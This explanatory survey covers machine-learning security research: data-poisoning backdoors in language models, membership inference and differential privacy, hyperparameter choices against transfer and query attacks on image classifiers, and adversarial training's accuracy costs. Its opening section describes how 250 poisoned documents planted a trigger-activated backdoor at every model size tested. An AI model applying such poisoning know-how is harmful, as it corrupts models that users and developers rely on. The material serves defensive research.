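In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used a mostly harmless backdoor that made a model produce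 gibberish after a trigger.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not work.

The number of poisoned documents required clearly did not grow in proportion to the clean data, though it may not be exactly constant. Souly and colleagues tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the minimum could vary with model size anywhere between 100 and 250. When they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

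These results are weak evidence about overfitting, because the models wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish when it followed new text. They had learned the attacker's rule and applied it to new inputs. The backdoor also does not depend on memorising any single document, since removing one of 500 would probably change nothing. Souly and colleagues suggest that large models resist the dilution of poisoned documents by clean data because they learn from fewer examples, which also makes them useful.

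The practical danger is less certain. Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and it gradually weakened as they continued training on clean text. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents.

One defence is to remove outliers from the training data, on the assumption that poisoned examples look unusual. Feldman's argument suggests that this may reduce accuracy, because rare but genuine examples also look unusual and may be removed too.

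### Settings that change exposure

Regularization (weight decay and other methods of limiting overfitting) usually reduces the average attacker's advantage. Yeom and colleagues give a formula for models that predict a number with normally distributed errors. If the typical error is twice as large on new data as on training data, an attacker who knows both error sizes has an advantage of 32 percentage points. If a penalty on the weights narrows the difference to 10%, the advantage falls to about 5 points.

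Regularization protects unusual records less reliably. Carlini and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with weight decay, early stopping and data augmentation (adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training images). Their LiRA attack still identified 8.4% of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Stronger augmentation made networks harder to attack, and greater width made them easier to attack. The choice of optimizer had little effect.

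Lowering confidence after training does not help against an attacker who adjusts for it. Dividing every logit by a temperature of 2 halves both the distance between the averages of LiRA's two distributions and their spread, so an attacker who applies the same temperature to the shadow models can separate members from non-members as well as before.

The effect of label smoothing is harder to predict, because it pulls the logit gap for every training image towards one finite value, about 4.5 in the earlier ten-class example. Suppose the gap for some image is normally distributed with mean 4.5, and the standard deviation is 0.3 if the image was in the training set and 2 if it wasn't. A gap of 4.5 is then almost seven times as likely for a member. Smoothing could therefore replace one clue to membership with another, and a developer would have to run a calibrated attack to find out whether it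 helps.

Differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence the final model. For classifiers, the usual method is to add random noise to the gradients during training. In the simplest form of the guarantee, replacing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome of training by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Yeom and colleagues prove that a membership attacker's advantage is then at most e^ε − 1. This bound is 10.5 percentage points for ε = 0.1, but for ε above 0.69 it exceeds 100 points and no longer limits the attacker.

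The same guarantee is more informative at low false positive rates. "The attacker guesses member" is one possible outcome, so its probability can be at most e^ε times as high for a member as for a non-member:

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can detect at most 0.27% of members if ε is 1, and at most 5.5% if ε is 4. If ε is 8, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Carlini and colleagues report preliminary evidence that even guarantees too weak to be meaningful in theory may stop attacks at low false positive rates.

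The protection can reduce accuracy, and Yeom and colleagues note that it may do so at the small values of ε their bound requires. Accuracy is likely to fall most on rare cases, because if no single record can influence the model much, the model cannot learn a new type of weapon from one photograph. The guarantee also weakens when an attacker controls many records. With 250 planted documents, the factor becomes e^(250ε), which is about 70 billion even when ε is 0.1.

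### Do overfitting and memorisation explain the side effects of defences?

A defence against one attack often makes another attack easier or harder. Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation cause these side effects. A defence may increase, reduce or rely on either one, which changes the model's exposure to other risks. The factors they list as influencing the two include training set size, model capacity, the number of rare cases and the distance of training examples from the class boundary. They surveyed earlier studies of side effects, then used their framework to predict two that nobody had examined, and report that experiments confirmed both.

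Differential privacy fits the conjecture well, since it limits the influence of each record, which makes membership inference harder. Watermarking also fits. The owner trains a model on unusual examples in order to prove later that a copy is stolen, and this works only if the model memorises them.

Adversarial training fits the conjecture only if one specifies what the model has overfitted or memorised. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fit fewer wrong labels, which should make those mislabelled examples harder to identify as training data. But Yeom and colleagues found that such networks can reveal more overall about which images were in the training set, because their robustness carries over poorly to new images. Adversarial training can therefore reduce memorisation while increasing overfitting, and one cannot tell from the conjecture alone which effect will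 be larger.

Backdoors are a more serious problem. The gap between the poisoned language models' training and test performance would not have revealed the attack, and each poisoned document's memorisation score would probably be close to zero. A broader definition of memorisation that includes learning a pattern from a group of rare examples would cover the backdoor, but it would also cover much of what developers want a model to learn.

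The conjecture is also hard to refute. It names two causes and several factors, which can push in opposite directions, so it can explain many results once they are known. One factor, how distinguishable a model's outputs are between different datasets, comes close to describing what membership inference exploits and explains little about why the leak occurs. A stricter test would predict the size of a side effect from a memorisation score measured beforehand. Hayes and colleagues found that the documents easiest to identify as members were no easier to extract, which shows how difficult such a prediction could be.

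## Learning rate, weight decay and batch size against two kinds of attacker

A setting can protect a classifier from one attacker and expose it to another, even when both want the same wrong prediction. Zimmer and Karame tested four settings that developers have to choose anyway: learning rate, weight decay, batch size and momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next). They used a transfer attack and a query attack that relies on the target's scores, and found that lowering the learning rate makes the transfer attack harder but the query attack easier.

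### From the learning rate to the attack

Their explanation starts with the shape of the training loss around the final weights. A solution is sharp if the loss curves steeply as the weights change, and flat if it doesn't. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w and equals ½hw², where h is the curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh at each step. If h is greater than 2/η, this multiplier is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and leaves w further from it than before. At a learning rate of 0.1, training cannot settle in a minimum with a curvature above 20. At 0.0001, the limit is 20,000. Momentum raises both limits by the same factor.

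A low learning rate therefore allows sharp solutions but does not force training to find one. Zimmer and Karame rely on earlier experiments for evidence of how the learning rate affects the solution that training finds. In gradient descent on the full training set, the sharpness of the final solution is inversely related to the learning rate, and this roughly holds for small batches too. Other studies they cite link flatter solutions to a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size. The product of learning rate and weight decay also seems to act as a hidden penalty on how fast the outputs change with the input.

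If the loss is flat in the weights, meaning that it hardly reacts to small changes in them, it should also be smooth in the input. This is because a network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, so a small change to an input has the same effect on that layer's output as some small change to the weights. But this equivalence holds for one input at a time, and the size of the matching weight change depends on the input and the weights. Zimmer and Karame measured the curvature with respect to the input on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that it rose as the learning rate fell. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, tested training methods that directly penalize sharpness in the weights and called the resulting effect on the input "marginal and unstable".

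Smoothness matters because it limits how small a successful perturbation can be. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the prediction, g the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input, and σ the curvature. Zimmer and Karame use an earlier result that any successful perturbation has a Euclidean size of at least

c/g − 2σc²/g³

With c = 1 and g = 4, the minimum is about 0.22 for a curvature of 1 and 0.125 for a curvature of 4. At a curvature of 8 it is zero, so it guarantees nothing. The formula doesn't depend on the number of queries, so it applies to every attacker, including one who has the weights. If smooth models are still easier to fool with transfer attacks, there must be another reason.

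Zimmer and Karame's reason is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the substitute and the target. It is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks*, derive an approximation for small perturbations of size ε:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × gradient similarity × g

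Zimmer and Karame trained one substitute at a learning rate of 0.1 and compared its gradients with those of targets trained at various rates, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The median similarity was about 0.25 for targets with high learning rates and approached 0 as the rate fell. At a similarity of 0.25, a transfer attack has about a quarter of the effect of an attack that follows the target's own gradient.

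However, a smoother model's gradients don't always align more closely with those of other models. When Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained substitutes with increasingly large perturbations, the substitutes became steadily smoother, but their gradients became less similar to those of an ordinary target. Transfer attacks built on these substitutes became more successful at first, then less successful. Label smoothing also produced smoother substitutes with less similar gradients, and transfer attacks from those substitutes worked less well.

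### What the transferability bound proves

Zimmer and Karame also offer a theoretical argument, based on an upper bound from *TRS* (2021), a paper about making ensembles harder to attack. The bound limits the probability that an adversarial example fools both the substitute and the target. It is the sum of two fractions, one for each model, and each fraction has the form

average loss / (L − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²)

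Here L is the lowest loss the model gives to any wrong label, B is its largest gradient, S is the highest similarity between the two models' gradients on any input, and σ is the model's highest curvature. The bound holds only if both denominators are positive, which requires a small perturbation limit ε.

The bound guarantees that transfer is rare if both models fit ordinary inputs well, reject wrong labels firmly, are smooth, and have small gradients that point in different directions. A less smooth model has a higher curvature σ, which makes the denominator smaller and the bound larger. Zimmer and Karame state instead that the bound falls when the target becomes less smooth, but only the drop in gradient similarity can reduce it.

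That drop changes the formula's result only slightly. Suppose the target has an average loss of 0.2, with L = 5, B = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5. Lowering S from 0.25 to 0 reduces the target's fraction from 6.8% to 6.6%. If the curvature also rises from 1 to 4, the fraction rises to 8.7%. If a low learning rate makes the target less accurate, its average loss is also likely to rise, which weakens the guarantee further.

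*TRS* recommends smoothness for the same reason. Two models can have class boundaries in almost the same place even if their gradients are at right angles nearly everywhere, so dissimilar gradients alone don't prevent transfer. The paper's training method makes ensemble members both smooth and dissimilar. The bound therefore doesn't explain why rougher targets would resist transfer attacks, so Zimmer and Karame's claim depends on their measurements.

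| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| A higher learning rate leads to a flatter solution | Stability argument for simple cases, experiments for networks |
| A flatter solution is smoother in the input | Partial theory, measurements on 100 images, conflicting evidence on the size of the effect |
| A smoother model needs larger perturbations | Proof, if the gradient's length stays the same |
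| A smoother target has gradients more like the substitute's | Measurements against one substitute |
| Less similar gradients reduce transfer | Approximation for small perturbations, and a proof of an upper bound |
| A rougher target reduces transfer | Experiments only; the bound points the other way |

### Changing one setting at a time

Zimmer and Karame's main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained each network for up to 200 epochs with early stopping, changed one setting at a time from its default, and averaged three runs. The defaults were a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005, a momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128.

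Both attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255, and each was run on 1,000 test images. The transfer attack was Common Weakness, which builds each adversarial example against several substitutes at once and looks for a region where the loss is high and flat, so that the example still works on a slightly different model. It used ten substitutes with various architectures, all trained with default settings. The query attack was Square, the random search described earlier, with 500 queries per image.

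Their formula for robust accuracy counts every image whose prediction the attack doesn't change, even if that prediction was already wrong. This may make the less accurate networks look better than they are.

| Setting changed from the default | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0% | 26–34% |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
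| Learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Weight decay 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |
| Momentum 0.8 | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| Momentum 0.99 | 84% | 4% | 17% |
| Batch size 32 | 94% | 0% | 36% |
| Batch size 1,024 | 93% | 12% | 36% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% |

Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 0% to 48%, but it halved robust accuracy against query attacks, from 26% to 13%, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 points. Almost all of the gain against transfer attacks came at learning rates below 0.004, where ordinary accuracy was already falling. Raising the rate above the default didn't help against query attacks, since robust accuracy was still 26% at 0.4.

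The query results are noisy. The default network appears in all four series of experiments, and its robust accuracy against queries was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%. Testing on 1,000 images gives a sampling error of only about 1.4 points, so some of this spread probably comes from differences between training runs. The drop to 13% at the lowest learning rate is too large to dismiss as noise, but most of the differences for the other settings could be noise.

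Weight decay fits the explanation only partly. Reducing it helped against transfer attacks, but erratically, with robust accuracy of 27%, 41% and 18% at weight decays of 0.000002, 0.000004 and 0.000008. Increasing it should have made the network smoother and more resistant to query attacks, but at 0.01 robust accuracy against them fell to 16%, probably because pulling the weights so strongly towards zero damaged the network in other ways.

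Changing momentum between 0.8 and 0.95 had almost no effect. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 makes past steps add up to about ten times as much movement, so it should act like a much higher learning rate. At 0.99, the network did worse on unaltered images and against attackers who query it.

Larger batches gave the best trade-off. With 1,024 examples per batch, robust accuracy against transfer attacks rose to 12%, ordinary accuracy fell by 2 points, and there was no sign of a loss against query attacks. The ratio of learning rate to batch size cannot explain the effect of large batches by itself. Raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 divides the ratio by 16, as does lowering the learning rate to about 0.006. But robust accuracy against transfer attacks was 27% with the large batch, compared with 5% at a learning rate of 0.004 and 1% at 0.008.

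In these single-network tests, robust accuracy against transfer attacks exceeded 5% only when ordinary accuracy was 93% or lower. Low ordinary accuracy did not guarantee this, as the network with a momentum of 0.99 shows. Still, networks that learn the task less well may use different patterns than the substitutes do, which would make attacks harder to transfer whether or not the attacked network's loss is rough.

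### Ensembles and ImageNet

Zimmer and Karame report gains of up to 64 percentage points against transfer attacks and 28 against query attacks, using ensembles whose members each trained on a separate part of the data. The largest gains from changing a single network's learning rate were 49 and 16 points, respectively.

They tested two kinds of ensemble, both of which average the logits of three, five or seven networks. In a deep ensemble, every network trains on all the data, while in a distributed ensemble each trains on its own share. The table gives results for seven networks, with the data in the distributed ensemble divided evenly by class.

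| Ensemble of seven | Learning rate | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 0.1 | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| Deep | 0.0001 | 87% | 52% | 28% |
| Distributed | 0.1 | 86% | 63% | 41% |
| Distributed | 0.0001 | 65% | 61% | 20% |

Averaging seven networks helped against query attacks at both learning rates, perhaps because it smooths out the roughness of individual networks. It hardly changed the results against transfer attacks unless the networks were trained on separate data. Splitting the data raised robust accuracy from 0% to 63% with default training settings, and lowering the learning rate to 0.0001 did not raise it further.

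The number of networks mattered as much as the learning rate. At the default settings, the distributed ensembles' robust accuracy against transfer attacks rose from 7% with three networks to 45% with five and 63% with seven, while their ordinary accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. With more networks, each one trains on less data, so its training is less like the substitutes' training.

Robustness to transfer attacks and robustness to query attacks don't always conflict. In their appendix, Zimmer and Karame test a distributed ensemble of five MobileNetV2 networks, each trained on a share of the data with a different mix of classes. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.02 raised robust accuracy from 12% to 54% against transfer attacks and from 34% to 42% against query attacks, while ordinary accuracy fell by 4 points. At learning rates below 0.001, robustness to query attacks fell sharply.

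On ImageNet, the results went in the expected direction, but the losses in accuracy were much larger. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but it lowered ordinary accuracy from 69% to 47% and robust accuracy against query attacks from 34% to 12%. Few operators would accept two 22-point losses for a 9-point gain.

The team's earlier ensemble study also suggests that training settings matter, though its results depend heavily on the test. Andreina and colleagues trained distributed ensembles in which each network tuned its own learning rate, momentum and weight decay on its share of CIFAR-10. In some ensembles, they also varied the architecture, the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule. They then used regression to estimate the separate effect of each choice on robust accuracy against three versions of the Common Weakness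 attack. Independent tuning added about 35 points, and each extra network added about 3. Varying the architecture, the optimizer or the schedule had no significant effect.

The effect of tuning is probably smaller than 35 points, because the ordinary ensembles trained on all the data, so the regression counts any effect of splitting the data as an effect of tuning. For seven networks, the effect of splitting could be large, since Zimmer and Karame measured 63% robust accuracy from splitting without tuning, and Andreina and colleagues measured 73% with both splitting and tuning under the main version of the attack. For three networks, the corresponding figures are 7% and 59%, so tuning probably mattered there.

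The benefit also depended on the dataset. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, independent tuning added 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Robust accuracy was already about 94% without it, so there was little room for improvement.

The two studies also report different baselines. Under Common Weakness with the same limit of 8/255, Andreina and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 ensembles had a robust accuracy of 31% to 39%, while Zimmer and Karame's deep ensembles with default settings had 0%. Differences in the substitutes, the networks or how the researchers ran the attack can evidently matter as much as the training settings under study.

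### Searching for a compromise

Developers usually don't know which attack to expect, so Zimmer and Karame searched for settings that help against both. They used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that starts with random configurations and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. It tried 100 configurations of the four settings. The two goals were high ordinary accuracy and a high value for the lower of the two robust accuracies, so a configuration could not score well by resisting only one attack.

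For each kind of model, they chose the most robust configuration that lost no more than 5 points of ordinary accuracy compared with the single-network baseline. The last column shows how many more points adversarial training achieved against transfer attacks and query attacks, in that order.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries | Lead of adversarial training |
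|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87% | 51% | 30% | 18 and 38 points |
| Deep ensemble of seven | 90% | 47% | 46% | 22 and 22 points |
| Distributed ensemble of five | 87% | 62% | 44% | 7 and 24 points |
| Distributed ensemble of three, uneven classes | 90% | 51% | 47% | 18 and 21 points |

The paper compares the tuned single network with an average over all the configurations from the earlier experiments. That average was 92% for ordinary accuracy and 8% and 28% for robust accuracy. Compared with the default network, tuning gained 51 points against transfer attacks and lost 8 points of ordinary accuracy. The tuned network's 30% against query attacks is within the range the default network had already achieved.

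The chosen learning rates ranged from 0.0017 to 0.145 across the four models, so they don't support a simple rule. The tuned single network had a learning rate of about 0.13, slightly above the default, with a batch size of 1,024 and a weight decay about 24 times lower than usual. The product of learning rate and weight decay was more consistent, at least three times lower than the default in all four models. This fits the idea that the product acts as a hidden penalty, though four configurations are weak evidence.

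Adversarial training was far more robust than tuning and barely less accurate. The adversarially trained single network had 86% ordinary accuracy, and 69% and 68% accuracy under the two kinds of attack. Tuning still beat JPEG compression, a low-compute defence that compresses each image before classification, by 16 points against transfer attacks, and matched it against query attacks.

The advantage of tuning is that it takes less compute. Zimmer and Karame report that their recommended settings needed 41 epochs on average, compared with 186 for the defaults, while adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model. But the 41 epochs don't include the search, which involved training and attacking networks with 100 different configurations. A developer who has to repeat the search for each new dataset would save much less compute.

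### Stronger attackers

All ten substitutes in the transfer attack had default settings, and the attacker didn't try to match them to a target with unusual settings. Andreina and colleagues describe a stronger attacker, who doesn't have the target's weights but knows its architecture, training data and hyperparameters, and so would train substitutes with the defender's settings. Zimmer and Karame don't test this in their main experiments or their appendix.

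Their measurements of gradient similarity have the same limitation. The substitute was trained at a learning rate of 0.1, so the similarity may have fallen because the targets became rougher or because the targets' settings moved away from the substitute's. A researcher could separate these explanations by training two networks at 0.0001 from different random starts and comparing their gradients. If the similarity is still close to 0, copying the defender's settings would do little to help the attacker. If it is about 0.25, much of the protection comes from the mismatch in settings.

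An attacker who doesn't know the training settings can still train better substitutes. Zhang and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss, produced substitutes with gradients similar to those of many differently trained models. When training also included a penalty on the input gradients, transfer attacks were substantially more successful than with existing methods, and they also worked against three commercial image services. These substitutes would be a harder test for a network trained with a low learning rate.

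The query attack was also weak. It was limited to 500 queries, a twentieth of what Dashtbani and colleagues allowed Square, so many images may have survived only because the attacker ran out of queries. Higher learning rates may therefore delay the attack without stopping it. This could still be useful if an operator can detect or block someone who sends thousands of similar images. Zimmer and Karame did not test attacks that use only the predicted label.

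An attacker with full access to the weights can follow the target's own gradient instead of a substitute's, so dissimilar gradients no longer offer any protection. The formula for the smallest successful perturbation also suggests that a rougher network would be easier to fool. If a gradient-based attack failed on such a network, a developer should suspect gradient masking. Ordinary training offers little protection against these attacks, as Xuan and colleagues' baseline network showed.

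An attacker without the weights can try a transfer attack first and turn to queries if it fails. The tuned single network withstands the transfer attack on 51% of images and the query attack on 30%, so it withstands both on at most 30% of images and possibly on none. The adversarially trained network withstands them on 69% and 68%, so it withstands both on at least 37%.

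## What a classifier loses when it is made insensitive

Adversarial training beat every combination of ordinary settings that Zimmer and Karame tried, because it lowers input sensitivity directly. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and researchers disagree about how much of that loss is unavoidable. A classifier can become so insensitive that its prediction stays the same after the true class has changed.

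### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that minimize the average loss L over the training examples. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause near each example:

min over w of the average of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x′, y) ]

Here x is a training input, y is its label and x′ is an altered copy of x. A program can't find the exact maximum for a neural network, so it uses a few steps of PGD to approximate it before each weight update. With ten steps, each update takes about 11 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

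An attacker who can change each feature of a linear classifier's input by ε can shift the logit by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which came to 1.5 for the linear weapon filter. Adversarial training would therefore subtract 1.5 from the logit of every weapon photograph, add 1.5 to the logit of every other photograph, and train as usual. Shrinking the weights reduces this shift, so a feature keeps its weight only if it separates the classes by more than the attacker can change it.

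The limit ε is the main setting, and raising it can lower ordinary accuracy a lot with little gain in robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two versions of ReBAT, an adversarial training method, on CIFAR-10. Using a larger limit after the first cut in the learning rate lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

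Developers can also vary the limit during training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a method that draws the limit at random and sometimes sets it to zero. A ResNet-18 trained this way classified 92.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, 80.4% at a limit of 2/255 and 43.5% at 8/255. Giving unaltered images more weight raised accuracy on them to 92.8% and accuracy at 8/255 to 44.9%. With a larger network, the same change raised accuracy on unaltered images by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 points.

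TRADES separates accuracy from stability and lets the developer set the balance. Its loss for one example is

L(w, x, y) + β × max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of D(x, x′)

where D measures how much the network's probabilities for x and x′ differ. The second term doesn't use the label, so it rewards stable predictions whether or not they are right. With β = 0, TRADES is ordinary training. With a very large β, the network could minimize the loss by giving every input nearly the same probabilities, which would be perfectly stable and useless.

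The two terms correspond to two kinds of failure under attack. A network with 86% ordinary accuracy and 57% robust accuracy gets 14% of inputs wrong without an attack, and an attacker can flip another 29%. Raising β reduces the 29% but tends to increase the 14%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports the same pattern for another training method, where increasing a trade-off parameter lowered ordinary accuracy and raised robust accuracy in both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

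### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Adding random noise to the training images would take far less computation than attacking them. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, explain why it helps so little. The mathematician Desmond Higham is among the co-authors. Suppose an input with n dimensions lies at a distance ε from a flat class boundary, and somebody adds noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε. The probability that the noise carries the input across the boundary is at most

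½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Even if the noise is ten times as large as the smallest successful attack, this probability is only about 1 in 10 million. Training on noisy images therefore seldom exposes a network to the perturbations that would fool it.

Sutton and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image that their gradient-based attack could flip. In the median pair, noise five times as large as the attack flipped about 3% of these test images at least once, and noise ten times as large flipped 41%. The second figure is far above the theoretical bound, possibly because the attack searched in only one direction and so overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were 40% shorter, 2,000 trials would flip more than half of the images.

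They also trained networks on noisy images. The table averages their test results over nine pairs of classes.

| Noise added to each pixel value in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correctly classified images that the attack could flip | Average Euclidean size of the smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| Up to ±0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| Up to ±0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
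| Up to ±1 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

The heaviest noise lowered accuracy by 9 points and left as many images open to attack as before. Results varied between pairs. For ships and trucks, the share of images that the attack could flip fell from 78% to 62%, but accuracy fell from 96% to 75%. The third column can miss small gains because the attack could make changes with a Euclidean size of up to 5, ten times a common limit for CIFAR-10. The last column could show such gains, but it improves little even with the heaviest noise. Sutton and colleagues warn that part of any increase may not be real, because a less accurate network misclassifies the images nearest the boundary, which removes them from the average.

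### Features that are useful but easy to reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) gives the best-known argument that making a classifier more robust must reduce its accuracy. In the paper's example, each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature, and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals y for 95% of inputs and −y for the rest, and each of 10,000 weak features is normally distributed with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

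A single weak feature has the same sign as the label y 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move every weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1.

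| Limit ε | Accuracy using the weak features | Accuracy using the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

A linear classifier that gives a weak feature a positive weight v gains 0.03v on average and loses εv under attack. Once ε exceeds 0.03, the loss is larger than the gain, so a robust classifier must drop the weak features, which leaves it with 95% accuracy. When ε is 0.01, the weak features are still worth using, so a classifier can be robust to very small perturbations without losing accuracy.

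The accuracy–sensitivity result for threshold classifiers concerned a fixed score, while here the trade-off comes from which features make up the score. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a class of simple models, where the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features. It would disappear if developers could replace these with equally informative robust features.

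*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) calls the example somewhat misleading because it suggests that non-robust features alone can give the best accuracy. In the paper's variant, neither kind of feature is perfect, and a classifier does best by combining them. The variant changes the explanation of ordinary training more than the conclusion about robustness, since an accurate classifier still relies partly on features an attacker can reverse.

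Tsipras and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the features most strongly correlated with the label, then added weaker ones. Past a certain point, each addition raised ordinary accuracy and lowered robustness.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

In the example above, neither more data nor better training can help, because the strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. Photographs may be different. If no change within the limit alters what people see, people can classify the photographs both accurately and robustly, so the robust features must contain enough information to do both. On this view, much of the measured loss comes from having too few examples to learn those features or training methods that fail to find them. Tsipras and colleagues note that with limited data, some weak correlations may come from noise. More data would remove these correlations.

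*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures the loss in accuracy for 186 networks on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests published defences with AutoAttack. The second and third columns describe the most robust network for each task. The last column averages over all the robust networks for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture.

| Task and limit | Ordinary accuracy, most robust network | Robust accuracy, most robust network | Best ordinary network | Average loss, same architecture |
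|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |

The comparison with the best ordinary network overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the architectures differ. The last column is fairer but still imprecise. The ordinary accuracies come from published papers and model collections with different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks at 8/255 trained on extra data. One robust ImageNet network was 0.4 points more accurate than the published figure for an ordinary network of the same architecture, although later recipes might raise the ordinary figure.

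The losses have shrunk over time. The average ordinary accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 networks rose from 84.6% for those published in 2020 to 91.4% for those published in 2024, and on ImageNet from 60.3% to 77.4%. The datasets and the limits stayed the same, so a large part of the loss in 2020 was avoidable. Rice and colleagues' experiment with extra images, which raised peak robust accuracy by almost 7 points, also supports the explanation that data are scarce. So does the large loss on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. But its classes are also harder to tell apart, so that result fits the other explanation too.

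These figures can't show how much accuracy would still be lost with unlimited data. The newest network in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, and even the most robust ones remain well below the best ordinary accuracy. An operator who needs a robust classifier today has to accept lower accuracy, whatever the cause.

### When the true class changes and the prediction does not

The robustness objective assumes that a change of size ε never alters the true class. If this assumption fails, training teaches the classifier to make mistakes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial example. Both start from an input that the classifier gets right and change it by no more than ε. A sensitivity-based example changes the prediction, while the true class is supposed to stay the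 same. An invariance-based example changes the true class, as judged by people, while the prediction stays the same.

The extreme case of insensitivity is a classifier that gives every input the same label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that no perturbation can change its prediction, so it is perfectly robust in the usual sense but completely vulnerable to invariance-based attacks.

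A one-dimensional example shows how a large ε forces the error. Suppose each input is a single number, which people call "other" below 0.5 and "weapon" above it. The data consist of harmless inputs at 0 and weapons at 1, so each input is 0.5 from the true boundary.

With ε = 0.3, a robust classifier must output "other" from −0.3 to 0.3 and "weapon" from 0.7 to 1.3. A threshold of 0.5 meets both requirements and is right everywhere.

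With ε = 0.6, the classifier must answer "other" from −0.6 to 0.6 and "weapon" from 0.4 to 1.6. These ranges overlap, so it can't do both. If it is robust at 0, it calls an input at 0.55 "other", although people would call it a weapon, and if it is robust at 1, it calls an input at 0.45 a weapon.

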